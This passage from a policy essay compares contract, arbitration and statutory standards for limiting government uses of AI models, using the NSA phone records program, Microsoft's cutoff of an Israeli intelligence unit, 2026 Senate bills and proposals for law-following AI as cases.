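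These arguments don't justify an unlimited clause. To justify one, the government's defenders would have to show that a clear restriction, agreed in advance and fixed for the life of the contract, endangers operations or takes decisions away from elected officials. But commanders can plan around such a restriction, and elected officials can refuse to sign it. The defenders also point to internal watchdogs and Congress, whose oversight would make the restriction unnecessary if they reliably learned how the executive was interpreting the law. Since 2001, they have often learned years late. The Pentagon may still insist on "all lawful uses" and buy only from companies that agree, as even Anthropic accepts, but its right to choose suppliers doesn't make its lawyers' interpretation more reliable.

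## Standards that do not rest on the customer's own reading

A contract can limit the government to lawful uses without letting its own lawyers settle what "lawful" means. It can refer to what courts have already decided, for example, or send disagreements to an outsider with a security clearance. Four questions help to compare such standards with a bare "all lawful uses" clause:

- Is the person who interprets the limit independent of the agency that wants to use the model?
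- Is the interpretation public, or does the supplier at least know it?
- Will the interpretation stay the same for the life of the contract?
- Does the limit take effect before the use, rather than in a lawsuit years later?

| Standard | Independent of the user? | Known to the supplier? | Stable? | Works before the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All lawful uses" alone | No | Only if the government publishes its reading | No | Often, because government lawyers usually review a program early |
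| Uses that published court decisions have upheld | Yes, though the user applies the decisions first | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Legal opinions shown to the supplier's cleared lawyers | No | Yes | No, but the supplier hears of changes | Yes, if notice comes first |
| A cleared outside arbiter | Yes, if both sides choose the arbiter | Yes | Yes, if rulings bind later disputes | Yes, if the use has to wait |
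| A conduct-based limit that the supplier enforces | Yes, but the supplier has interests of its own | Yes | Yes, if the contract fixes the wording | Only if the supplier can see or block the use |
| A statute | Courts are, but the executive reads it first | The text is; the executive's reading may not be | The text is | Only if officials obey it |

The NSA's phone records program is a useful test of all these standards. Suppose the NSA had needed a supplier's model to search the records in May 2006, when the FISA court first approved the program, and the contract had contained one of these standards.

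### Published court decisions

Under a contract that allowed only uses upheld in published decisions, the NSA could not have used the model, because no published ruling had approved bulk collection under Section 215. Government lawyers might have cited the Supreme Court's 1979 decision on dialed numbers, but that case involved a constitutional question about one suspect. A careful drafter would therefore require a decision on the same statute and a similar scale of collection.

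The drafter would also have to say which courts' rulings count. A district judge in New York upheld the program in December 2013, and an appeals court held it unlawful 17 months later. If a trial judge's ruling were enough, the NSA could have used the model for the program during those 17 months.

Waiting for a court ruling under this standard would take the government a long time. Courts have rarely ruled on intelligence programs, mostly because nobody could show standing, and the government can't ask an ordinary court for an advisory opinion. It would usually have to reveal the program and wait for someone to sue. Applied to everything the Pentagon does, the standard would also block harmless work that no judge has had reason to consider, such as predicting when trucks need repair. It makes sense only for a narrow category of uses, such as analyzing data about people in the United States.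 It would have a large effect there, because no court has ruled directly on whether agencies may buy location data that they would need a warrant to demand.

### Opinions shown to the supplier's lawyers

A less demanding contract would leave interpretation with the government but let the supplier see it. The government would show its legal opinions on specified uses to a supplier's lawyer with a security clearance. It would give notice, say 30 days, before relying on a new opinion, and the supplier could end the contract if its lawyer objected. The lawyer couldn't explain a classified objection to managers without clearances, so the contract would have to let the supplier end it without giving reasons.

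In May 2006 such a lawyer would have read the government's memorandum to the FISA court. A specialist in communications law would probably have noticed that it did not mention the statute protecting the privacy of phone companies' customer records. The supplier might still have stayed in the contract, because a federal judge had signed the order.

Disclosure would have made more difference to Stellar Wind in its earlier years, when no judge had approved it. The phone companies' lawyers could have seen that Yoo's memorandum left out *Youngstown*. If the government had also had a duty to explain changes, it would have had to tell them in March 2004 why the NSA's letters now named the White House counsel instead of the attorney general.

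Letting a cleared lawyer at each company read the government's legal opinions would cause little delay, since the opinions already exist. The main difficulty is secrecy, because each new reader adds some risk of a leak. The NSA dropped one company from its plans partly because the company's general counsel wanted advice from outside lawyers. But the government already trusts some employees of its AI suppliers with classified work, so one more cleared lawyer per company seems a modest addition.

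The supplier's right to leave also needs protection, because under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling the Pentagon might treat a refusal to continue as a supply chain risk. The contract should say that leaving under this procedure is not grounds for exclusion, although that promise might not prevent a later defense secretary from making a formal finding under the statute.

### A cleared outside arbiter

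An arbiter, perhaps a retired judge whom both sides accept, could decide whether the contract allows a disputed use. The FISA court's judges had two of the qualities such an arbiter needs, independence from the NSA and access to secrets, but they still approved the agency's phone records program. They heard from no opponent who could point out what the government's memorandum left out. A contract could provide one by letting a lawyer for the supplier, with a security clearance, argue the other side.

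Even then the program might have survived, since the New York judge upheld it after hearing from both sides. An arbiter gives the supplier a fair hearing but does not guarantee that it will win.

The delay would matter in combat, so the contract should let an urgent military use go ahead while the arbiter considers it. It would have mattered much less for phone records, which the government had already been collecting without a court order for more than four years. The government would also have to let a few more people see secret information, and it would probably insist on vetting them. That would give it some influence over who can serve as arbiter, which the parties could reduce by clearing several candidates before any dispute arises.

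An arbiter also can't rule on a use that nobody brings forward. Since a supplier may never learn how an agency uses the model on a classified network, the contract would have to require the agency to submit certain uses to the arbiter before they begin, such as any analysis of bulk data on Americans.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A limit that names the prohibited conduct avoids most arguments about the law. A contract term forbidding bulk analysis of Americans' call records would have covered the NSA's program regardless of how any judge read Section 215. But such a limit has to be enforced, and Tillipman argues that enforcement depends in practice more on the technical controls a supplier can maintain after deployment than on the contract terms.

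Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli intelligence unit is a recent example of a supplier enforcing its own standard against a military customer. Its standard terms prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that its cloud service, Azure, or its AI had harmed people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the terms.

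On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through broad surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Microsoft cut the unit off from certain storage and AI services (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services*, 2025).

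Microsoft thus acted within 50 days of the newspaper report, but it took much longer to find out about the surveillance. *The Guardian* reported that the system had been running since 2022, so the company apparently went about three years without knowing, or without recognizing, what the unit was storing. Its first review may have missed the calls partly because it focused on whether the technology had helped to target or harm people. The review also had limited information. Microsoft said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

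In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft president Brad Smith told employees that even the second review did not open the customer's files. Investigators looked at Microsoft's own financial accounts, internal documents and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of *The Guardian*'s report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

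The decision affected Microsoft's part in the surveillance more than the surveillance itself. According to *Guardian* reporting relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit, known as Unit 8200, appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the calls to Amazon's cloud. The customer may therefore have moved the most important material before Microsoft acted.

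The case still shows that a conduct-based standard can be easier to apply than a legal one. Microsoft didn't have to decide whether the surveillance broke Israeli or international law. Smith said the company was "not a government or a country" and, like any company, could decide what to sell. He also said Microsoft had applied its rule against mass surveillance in every country for more than two decades, so the customer had reason to expect it.

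In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft had instead reviewed uses in advance. It gave the Israeli government limited emergency help to rescue hostages, but the government had to ask for each kind of help, and Microsoft approved some requests and denied others. This meant a company had to make decisions during a hostage crisis, which is close to what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic.

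An AI supplier on a classified US network would probably be less able than Microsoft was to check how a customer uses its product and cut off service. Microsoft ran the data centers, so it could examine billing records and turn off services. Anthropic had no comparable access to Claude after delivery, and the president's June memorandum on AI in national security would rule out a similar cutoff in many cases.

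Toh and Mullins recommend that the government build more of its own AI. This could let it avoid suppliers' limits altogether, and limits on surveillance would then have to come from somewhere other than a contract.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

A statute would bind the Pentagon whether it bought a model or built one, but much would depend on the wording. In the phone records program, the word "relevant" failed to stop the collection, whereas the 2015 law's requirement of a specific search term left much less to interpret. Clear wording also takes little time to apply, and a published prohibition needn't reveal any operation. The delay is in passing the statute, because Congress has to agree.

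Several senators introduced bills after the dispute with Anthropic. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March, would bar AI from authorizing a nuclear launch and autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorization, MeriTalk reports. On 2 June, Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would also restrict domestic surveillance. It requires designated officials to make "high-consequence" decisions and to have the practical ability to override or stop the system, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). But under the bill's text (Gillibrand, U.S. Senate, 2026), the defense secretary designates which uses count as high-consequence. The definition lists "homeland-facing surveillance or monitoring" as an example, which should make it hard to leave out, though officials could still argue about what the phrase covers.

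Two senior Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced the most influential proposal on 8 June. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) linked it to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies for insisting on safeguards. The bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would bar the secretary from using AI, without a warrant based on probable cause, for the "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people reasonably believed to be in the United States. The same paragraph would ban collecting, querying or analyzing information about them when the Constitution doesn't permit it, "regardless of the origin of the data used".

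Much of the bill's language improves on the contracts. Ranking a city's two million residents by how likely they are to protest is plainly profiling. The bill also protects a foreign student in the city, whereas OpenAI's terms cover only US persons and nationals. Its reference to the data's origin would make it harder to argue that information from a broker isn't covered.

The bill's paragraph ends with an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If this applies to the whole paragraph, a Pentagon lawyer who thinks the ranking is lawful can conclude that the ban doesn't cover it. The exception may instead apply only to the words about collection and analysis, and a judge would hesitate to read it so broadly that the warrant requirement had no effect. But the bill already allows for exceptions in other statutes, so a government lawyer could argue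 that "provisions of law" must cover something more, such as executive orders. The senators' draft has much the same weakness as OpenAI's phrase "consistent with applicable laws".

The bill bans lethal force by autonomous systems without "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the Pentagon's own directive. It sorts systems into two levels by how dangerous a malfunction would be, but doesn't say how much a person has to decide at either level. The Pentagon's general counsel would take part in the legal reviews.

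Another provision gives people outside the executive branch a say before a weapon is used. The secretary could exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if it proves safer than the supervised alternatives, but only after notifying the congressional defense committees and waiting 30 days without an objection from any of them. This would be a strong check if it survived, but government lawyers would probably call it unconstitutional, citing *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress veto an executive decision.

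### The defense authorization bill

These ideas are most likely to become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version for fiscal 2027 whose AI provisions largely follow the Coons-Reed bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and the weapons would have to keep records of how they chose targets. The association says the text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile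 or target people in the United States. The strength of that ban will depend on whether the final text keeps the Coons-Reed exception.

The Senate committee's version would put much of Directive 3000.09 into a statute, which the Pentagon's leaders couldn't rewrite on their own. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would in effect override President Trump's June order to update the directive, by keeping humans involved in decisions to kill. But making the standard permanent doesn't define "appropriate." Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a Congressional Research Service analyst's view that it doesn't require manual control, so a person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The Senate text also leaves unclear whether the Pentagon could keep waiving the directive's reviews for urgent military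 needs.

The House version is weaker. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy, including procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group. Eight days earlier, a Senate motion to take up its committee's version had received only 50 of the 60 votes it needed. On 15 October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill. Supporters of Section 702 hope to attach its renewal to the same bill,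 so Congress could restrict AI surveillance and renew warrantless surveillance powers in one vote.

Basumallik and his colleagues describe a useful rule in the previous year's defense act, which requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days whenever it waives Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, though details can go in a classified annex. Congress could require similar notice when government lawyers adopt a new reading of a surveillance statute. Under such a rule, at least some members would have learned in 2006 what the executive thought "relevant" meant, within weeks of voting on the word. If the notice was classified, they still couldn't have explained the problem to voters.

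### AI systems that follow the law

Another proposal puts the legal check in the model. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argued that developers should design advanced AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the argument relied on an analogy with the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee who breaks the law on a manager's orders is still responsible for it, and O'Keefe and his co-authors wanted AI agents to have a similar duty of their own to obey the law.

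The attraction is timing. A model that refuses an illegal request stops the use before it starts, without waiting for a supplier to read about it in a newspaper. But somebody has to decide whose reading of the law the model follows:

- If the model accepts OLC opinions as binding, as executive branch employees do, it will follow the customer's reading, and the design adds little to an "all lawful uses" clause.
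- If it follows the supplier's legal views, the supplier becomes the interpreter, with the same objections that the Pentagon raised against Anthropic.
- If it predicts what an independent court would hold, it comes closer to an outside standard, but its predictions may change with retraining or with the way an analyst phrases the request.

A model of the last kind would probably have refused to help with Stellar Wind in 2001 if it had been given the public text of FISA and an honest description of the program. It might have helped with the phone records program, because a federal judge had signed the order. In both cases it would have depended on the NSA for the facts, as the FISA court did.

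A law-following model would also inherit the gaps in the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for conduct that is harmless when a person does it but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. Reading two million bought files is an example. If no statute forbids the ranking, a model that follows the law may still carry it out, so the supplier or Congress would need to forbid it explicitly.
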